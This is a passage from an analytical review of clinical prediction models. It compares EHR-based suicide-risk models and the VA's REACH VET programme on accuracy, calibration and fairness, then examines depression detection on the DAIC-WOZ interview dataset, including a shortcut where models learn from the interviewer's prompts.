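The earlier model's clearest weakness is that it overestimates the highest risks. In the 1% of visits it ranked as highest risk, the predicted rate of suicide attempts was 14.9% and the actual rate was 10.4%. For the ensemble, the predicted rate was 12.3% and the actual rate was 11.1%. This difference matters if doctors act on the probability itself. Simon and colleagues suggest a safety plan and advice on restricting access to means of self-harm when the predicted risk exceeds 10%, and a model that overestimates risk will put too many patients above that threshold.

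The earlier model's age can't fully explain its overestimates, because the newly fitted lasso overestimated by even more. Perhaps a regression adds too much when a patient has many overlapping risk factors, whereas the predictions of a forest or a network can level off. Health systems could correct much of the error by recalibrating the model on recent patients, which Shortreed and colleagues deliberately did not do. The problem was also confined to the top group. In the next 4% of visits, the observed rate was 4.3% for both models, while the earlier model had predicted 4.6% and the ensemble only 3.5%.

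The comparison may also slightly overstate the earlier model's performance, because some of the test visits had probably been used to build it, and the researchers couldn't identify and remove them. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (Walker, Shortreed and colleagues, 2021) had already tested the model on later visits not used to develop it. The AUC for attempts after specialist visits was 0.862, so the overlap doesn't explain the model's good ranking. The model overestimated risk on those visits too. In the top half-percent, the predicted risk was 17.4% and the observed risk was 12.0%.

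The accuracy first reported for predicting suicide deaths was not fully reproduced. Simon and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.861 for a separate 43-predictor model of deaths after specialist visits, but Walker and colleagues found 0.806. In the 2023 comparison, the simple model had an AUC of 0.823, the neural network 0.821 and the ensemble 0.837. But the 1% of visits that the simple model ranked as highest risk included 15.3% of the visits followed by a suicide, compared with 13.6% for the ensemble and 9.2% for the network. The intervals for the simple model and the ensemble overlap, so this doesn't establish which would find more of the patients who later die by suicide.

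### Different groups of patients

For suicide attempts after specialist visits, the simple model's AUC ranged from 0.830 to 0.861 across the recorded racial and ethnic groups. The best complex model for each group improved on it by at most 0.011. The gain was larger for men, from 0.825 to 0.843, than for women, from 0.858 to 0.865. A health system particularly concerned about missing men at risk would have somewhat more reason to use the ensemble.

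The ensemble wasn't the best model for every group, because the random forest it included did poorly for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. There were too few suicide deaths in these two groups, and among Black patients, to calculate confidence intervals for the models that predicted suicide death.

Haroz and colleagues tested the general medical version of the simple model at an Indian Health Service unit in the south-western United States, where 94% of the patients analysed were American Indian or Alaska Native. Its AUC for suicide attempts within 90 days was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for a random forest with 713 predictors developed at Vanderbilt University. Both models were poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted them to the local data.

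Haroz and colleagues suggest that the simple model transferred better because its builders chose predictors from known risk factors. The Vanderbilt model relied more on counts of billing and administrative codes, which vary with how each hospital keeps its records. The two models were also developed with different patients and kinds of care, so the result can't show that regression itself transfers better than a random forest.

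The unit's existing screening had an AUC of 0.66, but at its own threshold it was about as efficient as the simple model. Staff would have had to evaluate 39 visits flagged by screening to find one followed by an attempt, compared with 50 flagged by the model, and the intervals overlap. Screening missed nearly two-thirds of the visits that preceded an attempt and could not be adjusted, whereas staff could lower the model's threshold to find more patients.

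### What the neural network had to work with

The neural network in the 2023 study was small, with one or two hidden layers of at most 16 units each. It used the same kind of hand-built table as the random forest, so its input didn't include doctors' notes or the original sequence of visits. The study is strong evidence that a more flexible method adds little once experts have prepared the predictors. It didn't test a large network that learns its own features, such as the pre-trained record models.

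Notes could add information that diagnosis codes don't contain. Simon and colleagues point out that the coded records omit job loss, bereavement and relationship breakdowns. Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, add that some causes, such as intoxication or feelings of rejection, can change quickly. A network that used notes might account for a divorce before the visit, but not for one after it.

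### A score from two questions

An even simpler model did fairly well in a survey of American veterans. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026) compares machine learning with the PHQ-2, a questionnaire on low mood and loss of interest whose answers are added into a score from 0 to 6. The outcome was suicidal thoughts in the past year.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
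| PHQ-2 score alone | 0.80 |
| 9 predictors available in clinics | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| 32 predictors | 0.85 to 0.88 |

Each range covers five methods, including logistic regression and a neural network. Even the weakest method with 32 predictors beat the PHQ-2 by 0.05, while the best and worst methods differed by only 0.03. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more information.

The researchers call the gains statistically significant but "clinically modest". That fits the nine-predictor models, which added at most 0.03 to the AUC and sometimes did worse than the two questions, but it seems too dismissive of the 32-predictor models. Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88 cuts the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20% to 12%, whereas the ensemble in the 2023 study only cut it from 15.2% to 14.2%.

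A higher AUC could substantially increase the number of people found. Suppose that the scores of people with and without suicidal thoughts follow two bell curves of equal width, and a clinic accepts false alarms for 10% of those without such thoughts. The clinic would then find about 46% of those with suicidal thoughts at an AUC of 0.80, and 57% to 65% at an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. These figures are illustrative, and real scores won't follow the curves exactly.

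A better argument for the two questions is that a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has had suicidal thoughts can ask directly, which takes less time than collecting 32 predictors. The patient may not answer honestly, but the survey's outcome presumably depended on honest answers too. Predicting thoughts is also different from predicting attempts. Simon and colleagues report that a third of suicide attempts and deaths occurred among patients who had said on the PHQ-9 that they had no suicidal thoughts.

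The survey's AUCs can't be compared directly with those from the health systems, because the outcomes differ and the health-system studies counted visits, about ten per person. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* explains that counting visits gives more weight to patients who come often.

### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

All these models face the same difficulty, which is that very few visits are followed by an attempt and far fewer by a death. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and set out the arithmetic with the positive likelihood ratio. This is the share of people with the outcome whom a model flags, divided by the share of people without it whom the model flags. Multiplying the odds before the prediction by this ratio gives the odds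 for someone who has been flagged:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The pooled ratios in the review were between 6.5 and 9.9. The table shows what a ratio of 10 would achieve over one year.

| Outcome and population | Risk before | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
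| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

As with ADNEX, the value of a flag depends on how common the outcome is.

In the 2023 study, 0.65% of specialist visits were followed by a suicide attempt, or odds of about 1 to 153. Being in the ensemble's top 1% multiplied those odds by about 19, which gives the 11.1% in the results. For the earlier model, the factor was about 18. For half of the flagged visits to be followed by an attempt, the factor would have to be 153, eight times the ensemble's.

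Deaths are even harder to predict. Only 23 in every 100,000 specialist visits were followed by a suicide within 90 days. If a health system flags 1% of visits, or 1,000 in every 100,000, even a perfect model would have a positive predictive value of 2.3%. The simple model's was about 0.35%. Because deaths are so rare, researchers also have little data for choosing predictors, which may be why the death model lost accuracy on later patients.

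Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. In the studies that followed patients over time, the models classed more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low-risk. The reviewers recommend assessing the needs of everyone treated in hospital for self-harm and offering them effective aftercare, whatever their score.

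Simon and colleagues set a lower standard for usefulness. In the top 5% of specialist visits, 5.4% were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. They consider this similar to or better than the predictive value of accepted tools for stroke and heart disease, many of which predict events over several years. They propose using the score to prompt further assessment, alongside the doctor's judgement. Spittal and colleagues themselves cite a simulation in which a follow-up programme could be cost-effective if a model found at least 17% of cases at a specificity of 95%, meaning that it left 95% of the other patients unflagged. The minimum for cognitive behavioural therapy was 36%. The simple model found 43.7% of pre-attempt visits at almost exactly that specificity, so it would exceed both minimums if the simulation's assumptions held.

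The safety of using the score this way depends on how the clinic treats patients who aren't flagged. A flag that prompts an extra conversation can help some patients without taking care from others. But if the clinic stopped assessing patients who weren't flagged, it would withdraw care from the group that accounted for 56% of the visits followed by a suicide attempt.

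## The US veterans' suicide risk model and its replacement

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which treats about six million American veterans a year, has used a suicide risk model in everyday care since 2017. Its experience therefore offers evidence on both how well a model ranks patients and whether flagging them helps. The programme, REACH VET, scores everyone who has used VHA care in the past two years. Each month it flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility, more than 6,000 people in all. In June 2025 the VHA replaced the programme's short regression with a much larger model, after critics objected to the variables in the regression.

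### From 381 variables to 61

The VHA's first model, a proof of concept, was a logistic regression with 381 variables. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, compared it with a penalised regression with 61 variables. They used the records of all 6,360 VHA patients who died by suicide in fiscal years 2009 to 2011, along with a 1% sample of patients who were alive at the same dates. At the thresholds the VHA was considering, the smaller model identified about as many of the suicides as the larger one.

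McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, describes how the developers chose the 61. They began with forward stepwise regression, which starts with no predictors and keeps adding whichever one helps most. Ten-fold cross-validation told them how many predictors were worth including. An elastic net then picked the particular ones. It combines the lasso and ridge penalties by maximising

log-likelihood − λ × [α × Σ|b| + (1 − α) × Σb²]

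where the b's are the weights and α sets the mix. With α at 1 this is the lasso, and with α at 0 it is ridge regression. In between, it still removes predictors, but it is less likely than the lasso to keep one of several overlapping predictors and discard the rest. That is useful for hospital records, which contain many overlapping counts of visits and discharges.

Kessler says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that the smaller model could perform better, because accuracy eventually falls as variables are added. The 2017 paper reports only that the two models were comparable. But the 381-variable model had only about 17 deaths per variable, few enough to risk overfitting, compared with 104 for the 61-variable model.

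Kessler and colleagues also tried several machine-learning methods, which identified similar shares of the suicides. The best was Bayesian additive regression trees, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and averages many such sums. The 1% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 10.7% of suicides, and the top 5% for 28.1%. The VHA chose the penalised regression. Flexible methods might have gained more from a larger dataset, although Shortreed and colleagues later found only small gains with far more data.

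### What happens after a flag

A coordinator at each facility sees the flagged patients on a dashboard and alerts a clinician who treats them. The model doesn't choose the treatment, so the clinician reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and considers changes such as closer monitoring or a safety plan. A safety plan sets out what the patient can do and whom to call in a crisis.

McCarthy gives figures for how often staff completed these steps.

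| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

Staff reached about 32% of flagged patients in March 2017, 61% in December 2018 and 88% in September 2021 (the product of the last two rows). The main evaluation of the programme covers patients flagged between the first two dates, many of whom never received the outreach.

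### Whether flagging helps

Patients tend to enter the top 0.1% at an especially bad time, so many would improve afterwards without any help. To account for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, measured how flagged patients changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it. They subtracted the change among patients just below the threshold, in the next 0.2%. They then subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, which they calculated by applying the model to old records.

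For the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, the calculation looks like this:

| Period | Change in top 0.1% | Change in next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme, 2017–18 | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme, 2014–15 | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| **Difference between periods** | | | **−2 points** |

Adjusting for age and sex increased the estimated reduction to 5 percentage points. Later papers usually quote this figure, but it depends heavily on the adjustment. The groups' rates of recorded attempts had also been following slightly different trends before anyone was flagged, which makes this result less reliable than the results for appointments.

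Over six months, every 100 flagged patients completed about 31 more outpatient appointments than expected and had eight fewer psychiatric admissions. Among patients without a safety plan in the previous two years, the share who got a new one rose by about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but only 17% of flagged patients in this group got one within six months.

The evaluation found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and also found none. A hazard ratio below 1 would mean that the programme lowered the rate of suicide. The ratio was 1.25 at 12 months (interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (interval 0.68 to 1.24).

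The 24-month result is compatible with anything from a 32% fall in suicides to a 24% rise. The 12-month result makes a large early benefit unlikely, but not a small one. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients. They also suggest the programme may do less for the kind of patient who dies by suicide, since these patients are more often older men and tend to use more lethal methods than people who survive an attempt.

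Both studies evaluate the whole programme, so they can't separate the model's contribution from the outreach's. The same phone calls might have helped just as much if the VHA had chosen patients another way.

### How few of the deaths occur among flagged patients

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recalculated the old model's scores for five months in 2018 and counted outcomes in the 30 days after each scoring.

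| Monthly average | Suicide | Suicide or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 6.28 million patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Cases among the 6,276 flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| Share of cases not flagged | 98.1% | 85.5% |

Even a perfect model would have had a positive predictive value of only 2.9%, and flagged patients were 19 times as likely as others to die by suicide in the month after scoring. But if outreach had prevented every suicide among flagged patients that month, it would have prevented only about 2% of suicides among VHA patients.

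For the same reason, national totals are very weak evidence about REACH VET. *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows* (Slayton, 2026) reports 6,488 veteran suicides in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before. The programme could not have reached many of these people, since about half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had not been using services from either the VHA or the agency that runs veterans' benefits.

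Kessler now argues that the VHA would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money, if it concentrated on patients who had recently been in hospital. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020) describes an ensemble model for such patients. Among the 5% of patients the model ranked as highest risk, 1.2% died by suicide within a year of discharge, or about 0.1% a month. That is roughly twice the rate among patients REACH VET flagged in 2018. The two studies cover different years, so this is only a rough check on Kessler's estimate, but it suggests that the choice of whom to screen matters a great deal.

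### The objections to the old model

In a March 2024 report, the charity Disabled American Veterans objected that the REACH VET model used male veterans as its baseline and left out military sexual trauma, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024).

The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that reports on women, published its own investigation of the model the same year. It found that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women, according to Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but had no similar variable for any group of women. It also had no variable for military sexual trauma or violence by a partner, although both are linked to suicide among women veterans.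 The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021.

The critics could be this specific because the model was a list of 61 named variables. A reader can see that sexual trauma is missing from the list without patient records or statistical training.

The objection about the baseline is more serious if it concerns the data used to build the model. Men made up about 93% of the patients in the 2021 evaluation. If the data used to build the model were similar, men largely determined its weights, and any difference in how a risk factor works in women would have had little influence on them. Using men as the baseline group in the regression does not itself affect the predictions, because the baseline is the group whose weight is set to zero, and choosing women instead would leave every prediction the same.

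### What a demographic weight does

Race and sex enter a logistic regression in the same way as any other predictor. Suppose being a white man adds 0.6 to the log-odds, and two patients each have log-odds of −4.9 from their other variables, a risk of 0.74%. If one of them is a white man, his log-odds rise to −4.3 and his risk to 1.34%. If the cutoff for the top 0.1% at their hospital is a risk of 1%, he gets a call and the other patient doesn't. Because the number of places is fixed, a weight that raises one group's risk scores can push other patients off the list.

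A model gives white men higher risk scores when white men in its data died by suicide more often than other patients with similar records. Removing race gives otherwise identical patients the same score, but it makes the scores less accurate if the difference in death rates is real. In an invented example, a group of patients have the same record, and five-sixths of them are white and the rest Black. Within a year, 12 in 1,000 of the white patients and 6 in 1,000 of the Black patients die by suicide. Without race, the model gives all of them a risk of 11 in 1,000, which is nearly double the true rate for the Black patients and slightly too low for the white patients.

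The VHA would then flag more Black patients, and a slightly smaller share of all flagged patients would go on to die by suicide. A health system could reasonably accept this. It might also distrust the recorded difference, for example if coroners were more likely to record a Black veteran's suicide as an accident.

Data from Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, suggest that the old model already overestimated the risk of Black patients and women relative to others. The researchers compared 2,842 patients who died by suicide in 2017 and 2018 with 14,042 living patients from the same facilities whose scores fell in the same percentile. If the scores had fully captured the effects of race and sex, the two groups would have had about the same proportions of Black patients and women. Black patients made up 5.4% of those who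 died and 11.7% of the living patients, and women made up 4.2% and 7.7%. The figures cover only patients with recent clinical notes, which may distort them somewhat.

The complaint about women may still be valid, because a model can overestimate women's risk on average and yet be bad at identifying which women are in danger. Leaving out sexual trauma and partner violence could have that effect. The choice of outcome also matters, because men make up a larger share of those who die by suicide than of those who survive an attempt. A model trained only on deaths will therefore tend to rank men higher, whether or not it has a variable for sex. Training the model on attempts as well might help women more than removing a demographic weight.

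### Groups that no variable names

A model can also flag groups at different rates without having a variable for them. The old model did not include involvement with the criminal justice system, but Harris and colleagues found that veterans with such involvement made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those flagged. Other variables in the model, such as past suicide attempts or a diagnosis of drug or alcohol problems, were presumably correlated with it. Removing race could likewise leave large racial differences in who gets flagged.

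The old model missed 82.4% of suicides among these veterans, compared with 98.1% among all patients, partly because it flagged 1.5% of these veterans but only 0.1% of all patients. The 82.4% figure is very uncertain because only three or four of these veterans died by suicide each month.

Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) tried to improve predictions for this group in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, using 2021 data and counting suicide attempts as well as deaths. Adding a variable for legal involvement made no difference. Fitting a separate model to these veterans raised the positive predictive value from 11.7% to 12.4%, or about five more correct flags among the 672 patients flagged each month. This increase could easily be due to chance.

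Meerwijk and colleagues then added four predictors that clinicians had suggested: family conflict, severe pain, a positive screening for suicide risk, and a past attempt that caused injury. The positive predictive value was 12.1%, no better than before. They tested each model on the same patients it had been fitted to, which normally makes extra predictors look more useful than they are, so the lack of any gain is fairly convincing. A variable that clinicians consider important may not improve a model that already includes many related variables.

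### REACH VET 2.0

The new model drops race and ethnicity as predictors and adds military sexual trauma and partner violence. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises the 2026 *BMJ Mental Health* paper on the model. The developers used the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The model is an ensemble with 650 predictors, including clinical facts, demographic variables and characteristics of the area where a patient lives.

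The laboratory reports that the new model identifies cases better, concentrates more of the risk among the patients it ranks highest, and performs equitably across demographic groups. Its summary gives no figures for these gains. Even a model that flagged twice as many suicides as the old one would flag only about seven of the 179 patients who die by suicide in a typical month.

"Equitable" could mean that the model ranks patients equally well in every group, that it finds the same share of suicides in each, or that it is well calibrated in each. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Calibration is the hardest to achieve without race as a predictor if Black and white patients with the same records die by suicide at different rates. The area variables may partly stand in for race, since racial groups are unevenly spread across neighbourhoods. That could improve calibration,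 but it would also restore some of the influence of race that the VHA meant to remove.

The training data also overlap with the first years of the old programme, when staff were contacting flagged patients. If that outreach had prevented many deaths, the new model would underestimate the risk associated with the traits that led to a flag, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Since nobody has detected an effect on deaths, this distortion is probably small.

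### Whether accountability was gained or lost

A list of the new model's 650 predictors can show that race has been removed and sexual trauma is included, but not how the ensemble uses each predictor. Recorded sexual trauma could raise a woman's score, barely affect it or even lower it.

In the data from Dimambro and colleagues, 4.4% of the patients who died had a record of military sexual trauma, compared with 6.2% of living patients with similar scores. The most likely reason is that women report such trauma far more often than men, and women with a given score died less often. But veterans who disclose trauma may also get more care, which could make disclosure look protective. A reader could check whether a regression had learned this by seeing if the variable's weight was negative. To check the ensemble, someone with access to the model has to change the variable in many patients' records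 and see how their scores move, or use a post-hoc method such as SHAP.

The old model's readable formula made its inputs easy to criticise, but reading it was not enough to find out how well the model worked for each group. Harris and colleagues point out that its developers had not reported its positive predictive value or its accuracy for particular high-risk groups. These figures came out in 2025, eight years after the programme began, and the researchers needed patient records and VHA scripts to calculate them.

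Outsiders lost more than they gained. The VHA could have met the critics' main demands by adding two variables to the regression, dropping race and refitting it. An ensemble is worth its loss of transparency only if it predicts clearly better than such a regression when both use the same recent data. Outperforming the old regression, whose weights came from deaths between 2009 and 2011, would be a much easier test. Whatever the law requires it to disclose, the VHA could make up for some of the lost transparency by regularly publishing how many suicides and attempts occur among flagged and unflagged patients, separately for men, women and each racial group.

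### Adding clinical notes

Coded records show few signs of risk for many patients who die by suicide. In Dimambro and colleagues' study, only 14% of the patients who died by suicide had risk scores in the top 1%, and 36% were outside the top quarter. The researchers therefore looked for extra information in clinical notes written between 30 and five days before each death. They excluded the last five days because staff might have entered information after the patient died.

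The researchers turned the notes into numbers in two ways. One produced 516 scores from lists of words about themes such as family or pleasure. The other counted individual words and two-word phrases, with up to 27,479 counts per patient group. They then trained boosted trees to distinguish the patients who died from living patients with similar REACH VET scores. Because the patients were matched on these scores, an AUC above 0.5 means that the notes add predictive information to the old model.

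The notes improved predictions modestly, and most for patients at low and moderate risk. Models that used only the themes were generally less accurate than those that used word counts, though the themes are much easier for a doctor to interpret. Levis, Shiner and colleagues (2026) use decision trees in *Personalizing Suicide Risk Assessment* to look for interactions between coded variables and psychosocial themes in the notes. If any of these interactions also appear in new patients, a team could add them to a regression as named terms, as Yan and Tsaftaris did for falls.

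Ranking low-risk patients better may still not identify a group at high enough risk to act on. If 36% of the VHA's monthly suicides occur among the three-quarters of patients with the lowest scores, about 64 of these 4.7 million people die by suicide each month, or 14 per million. To find a group among them with the same risk as the patients REACH VET flagged in 2018, a model would have to use the notes to identify people at 40 times the average risk for low-scoring patients.

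## Detecting depression from recorded interviews

Unlike the veterans' notes, which contain what clinicians chose to write down, a recorded interview captures the patient's own words, pauses and tone of voice. Deep networks do especially well on sound and free text, so they should have a bigger advantage on interviews than on coded records.

Much of the evidence comes from DAIC-WOZ, a small public dataset that Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) presented in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues found in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* that 73 of 129 published results used DAIC-WOZ or a related dataset.

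### The recordings and their labels

DAIC-WOZ contains interviews with 189 people, a mix of American military veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. *EviDep* (2026) puts the total length at roughly 50 hours. The interviewer, Ellie, is an animated character on a screen. A person in another room controls Ellie and chooses from 191 fixed prompts, such as "could you tell me more about that?"

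Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about death and self-harm. Participants rate eight symptoms from 0 to 3, and researchers count a total of 10 or more as depression. The label is therefore based on self-report rather than a diagnosis. Even a perfect model could only reproduce the form's result, so it would be useful mainly when there is a recording but no completed form.

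The usual split has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (choosing settings and comparing versions) and 47 for testing. The organisers of an early competition withheld the test labels, and many researchers still report only development scores. In *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, Danylenko and Unold (2025) found test results in only 20 of 66 papers. Development scores tend to be too high because researchers pick the version that does best on those 35 interviews.

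The test set is also very small. After removing faulty recordings, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, had 45 test interviews, 14 of them with people who had depression. Suppose a model classifies 33 of the 45 correctly, or 73%. The standard error is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 45) = 0.066

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 60% to 86%. Calling everyone healthy would be right for 31 of the 45, or 69%, which is well inside that interval. The uncertainty is even greater for the people who matter most. If the model finds 10 of the 14 with depression, the interval for its detection rate runs from about 45% to 88%.

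Model rankings are unreliable with so few people. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tried 96 models on E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ with 275 interviews, 56 of them for testing. The best model in cross-validation ranked 20th on the test set, and the best model on the test set had ranked 41st in cross-validation.

### Words, pauses and pitch

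The best-known curated features for language come from LIWC, a program that calculates the share of a person's words in categories such as negative emotion, the body, death and first-person pronouns. In "I feel tired and I can't sleep", two of the seven words are "I", so the share of first-person pronouns is 29%. A logistic regression can use each share as a predictor.

Earlier research linked depression to frequent use of "I". Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, found no stable link in five English and Chinese datasets, perhaps because an interviewer's questions limit how people talk about themselves. In DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, participants with depression did use more words about negative emotion, the body and death. But LIWC ignores context, so it still counts the word "sad" in "I'm not sad".

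Yeh and colleagues also added the LIWC categories to features from deep networks and fitted simple linear models to the combination. Across the five datasets, the average score rose by 0.002 with one set of network features and fell by 0.008 with another. The word categories can help describe how a group of patients talks, but they added almost nothing to these predictions.

Voice features include the length of pauses, loudness and variation in pitch. *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (2026) reports that DAIC-WOZ participants with depression paused more often, while differences in their language were not statistically reliable. Boosted trees using both voice and language features had an AUC of only 0.63. Flatter pitch was among their most influential predictors.

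Kang and colleagues measured the timing of the conversation. Suppose Ellie speaks for 4 seconds, the participant waits 1.5 seconds, and the answer lasts 10 seconds, including 3 seconds of silence. The delay is 1.5 seconds, the silent share of the answer is 0.3, and the answer is 2.5 times as long as the question. The researchers calculated 24 such features for each question and answer, averaged them over the interview, and entered the averages into a logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

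They call this model fully interpretable, but its individual weights would be hard to interpret. The model includes both the silent share and the spoken share of an answer, which always add up to 1. It also includes both the answer's length minus the question's and the question's length minus the answer's. The ridge penalty splits the weight between the two features in each pair, so a reader has to combine their weights before drawing any conclusion about pauses.

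### Comparisons with larger models

Kang and colleagues compared the timing regression with two large pre-trained networks on the same interviews. RoBERTa processed the participants' words and WavLM the sound of their voices. The researchers kept both networks' weights fixed and trained only a small final part on the depression labels. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for people with and without depression. Labeling every test participant healthy would score 0.41.

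| Model | Development (33 interviews) | Test (45 interviews) | 95% interval for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on timing | 0.746 | 0.631 | 0.472 to 0.771 |
| RoBERTa | 0.690 | 0.631 | 0.474 to 0.769 |
| WavLM | 0.673 | 0.545 | 0.392 to 0.681 |
| Timing and RoBERTa combined | 0.804 | 0.669 | 0.509 to 0.806 |

The regression tied with RoBERTa on the test set, but the intervals are so wide that either model could be much better. The networks might also have done better with fine-tuning. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Longformer, a transformer for long documents, on the participants' words, and it scored 0.68 on the full test set of 47 people. That is 0.05 higher than the timing regression, but the test set is too small to show which model is better.

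Fine-tuned large models clearly outperform the timing regression on the development set. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.939 for fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, equivalent to two mistakes in 35 interviews. GPT-5.5, given four examples without fine-tuning, scored 0.763, close to the timing regression's 0.746. It is hard to know how close to 0.939 the fine-tuned models would score on new people. A network that Watawana and colleagues tested fell from 0.85 on the development set to 0.59 on the test set.

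Applying a model to a different set of recordings can be harder still. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt a published Chinese model that fits a logistic regression to features from a transformer. Its AUC was about 0.98 on its own dataset and 0.67 on another set of Chinese interviews. Using regression as the final step did not prevent the model from learning patterns peculiar to one dataset.

### What Ellie's questions gave away

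Some of the highest scores on DAIC-WOZ came from models that used Ellie's prompts as well as the participants' answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the prompts revealed who was depressed. They used two types of model, a Longformer and a graph network that links each word to the interviews containing it. They trained each type separately on Ellie's words and on the participants' words, then tested the models on the 35 development interviews. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

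| Model | Words it read | Macro-F1 | Mistakes in 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | Participant's | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 4 |
| Two graph networks that must agree on depression | Both | 0.90 | 3 |

The models that used only Ellie's prompts did at least as well as those that used the participants' answers. Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited the prompts to reach 0.90, the highest score anyone had reported for this dataset using text alone.

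Ellie's follow-up questions explain this. Ellie may ask whether a participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. If the participant says yes, the operator tends to follow with questions such as "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now". A model can therefore infer the answer from these questions without reading it, and people with a past diagnosis are more likely to have a high PHQ-8 score.

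Burdisso and colleagues traced the problem using the graph network, which gives a probability of depression to each word as well as to each interview. They listed the words that indicated depression and plotted where they occurred. These words appeared throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's prompts they clustered in one stretch after the halfway point, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts still scored 0.84, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

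A past diagnosis is a legitimate predictor, but a doctor can find out about it with one question. A model that depends on it will do little for people whose depression nobody has noticed, who are the ones screening is meant to find. The model may also fail when an interviewer asks different follow-up questions. Networks trained on medical images can learn similar shortcuts.

The later tests by Watawana and colleagues extended the finding to another dataset but gave mixed results on DAIC-WOZ. In an Italian dataset, a Longformer given only the interviewers' words scored 0.98, compared with 0.79 for one given the participants'. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer did worse with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), and the graph network did only slightly better with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). The advantage of Ellie's prompts on the 35 development interviews was therefore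 partly due to the peculiarities of that small group.

A readable model could have exposed the shortcut sooner if it had kept the speakers separate. A logistic regression with one yes-or-no predictor for each of Ellie's 191 prompts would probably have given a large weight to "do you still go to therapy now", and a reader would have seen that the model was using the interviewer's behaviour. If the regression had counted both speakers' words together, "therapy" would have looked like a sensible sign of depression.

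The timing regression might have the same problem in a less visible form. Of its 24 features, 14 describe Ellie's turns, either alone or in comparison with the participant's. If follow-up questions are shorter than others, the length of Ellie's turns could reveal a past diagnosis, and no reader would guess that from the weight on turn length. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose testing the participant's timing alone. Training a model on only the interviewer's side is a more reliable check than reading weights, and it also works for black-box models.

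### Language models that rate symptoms

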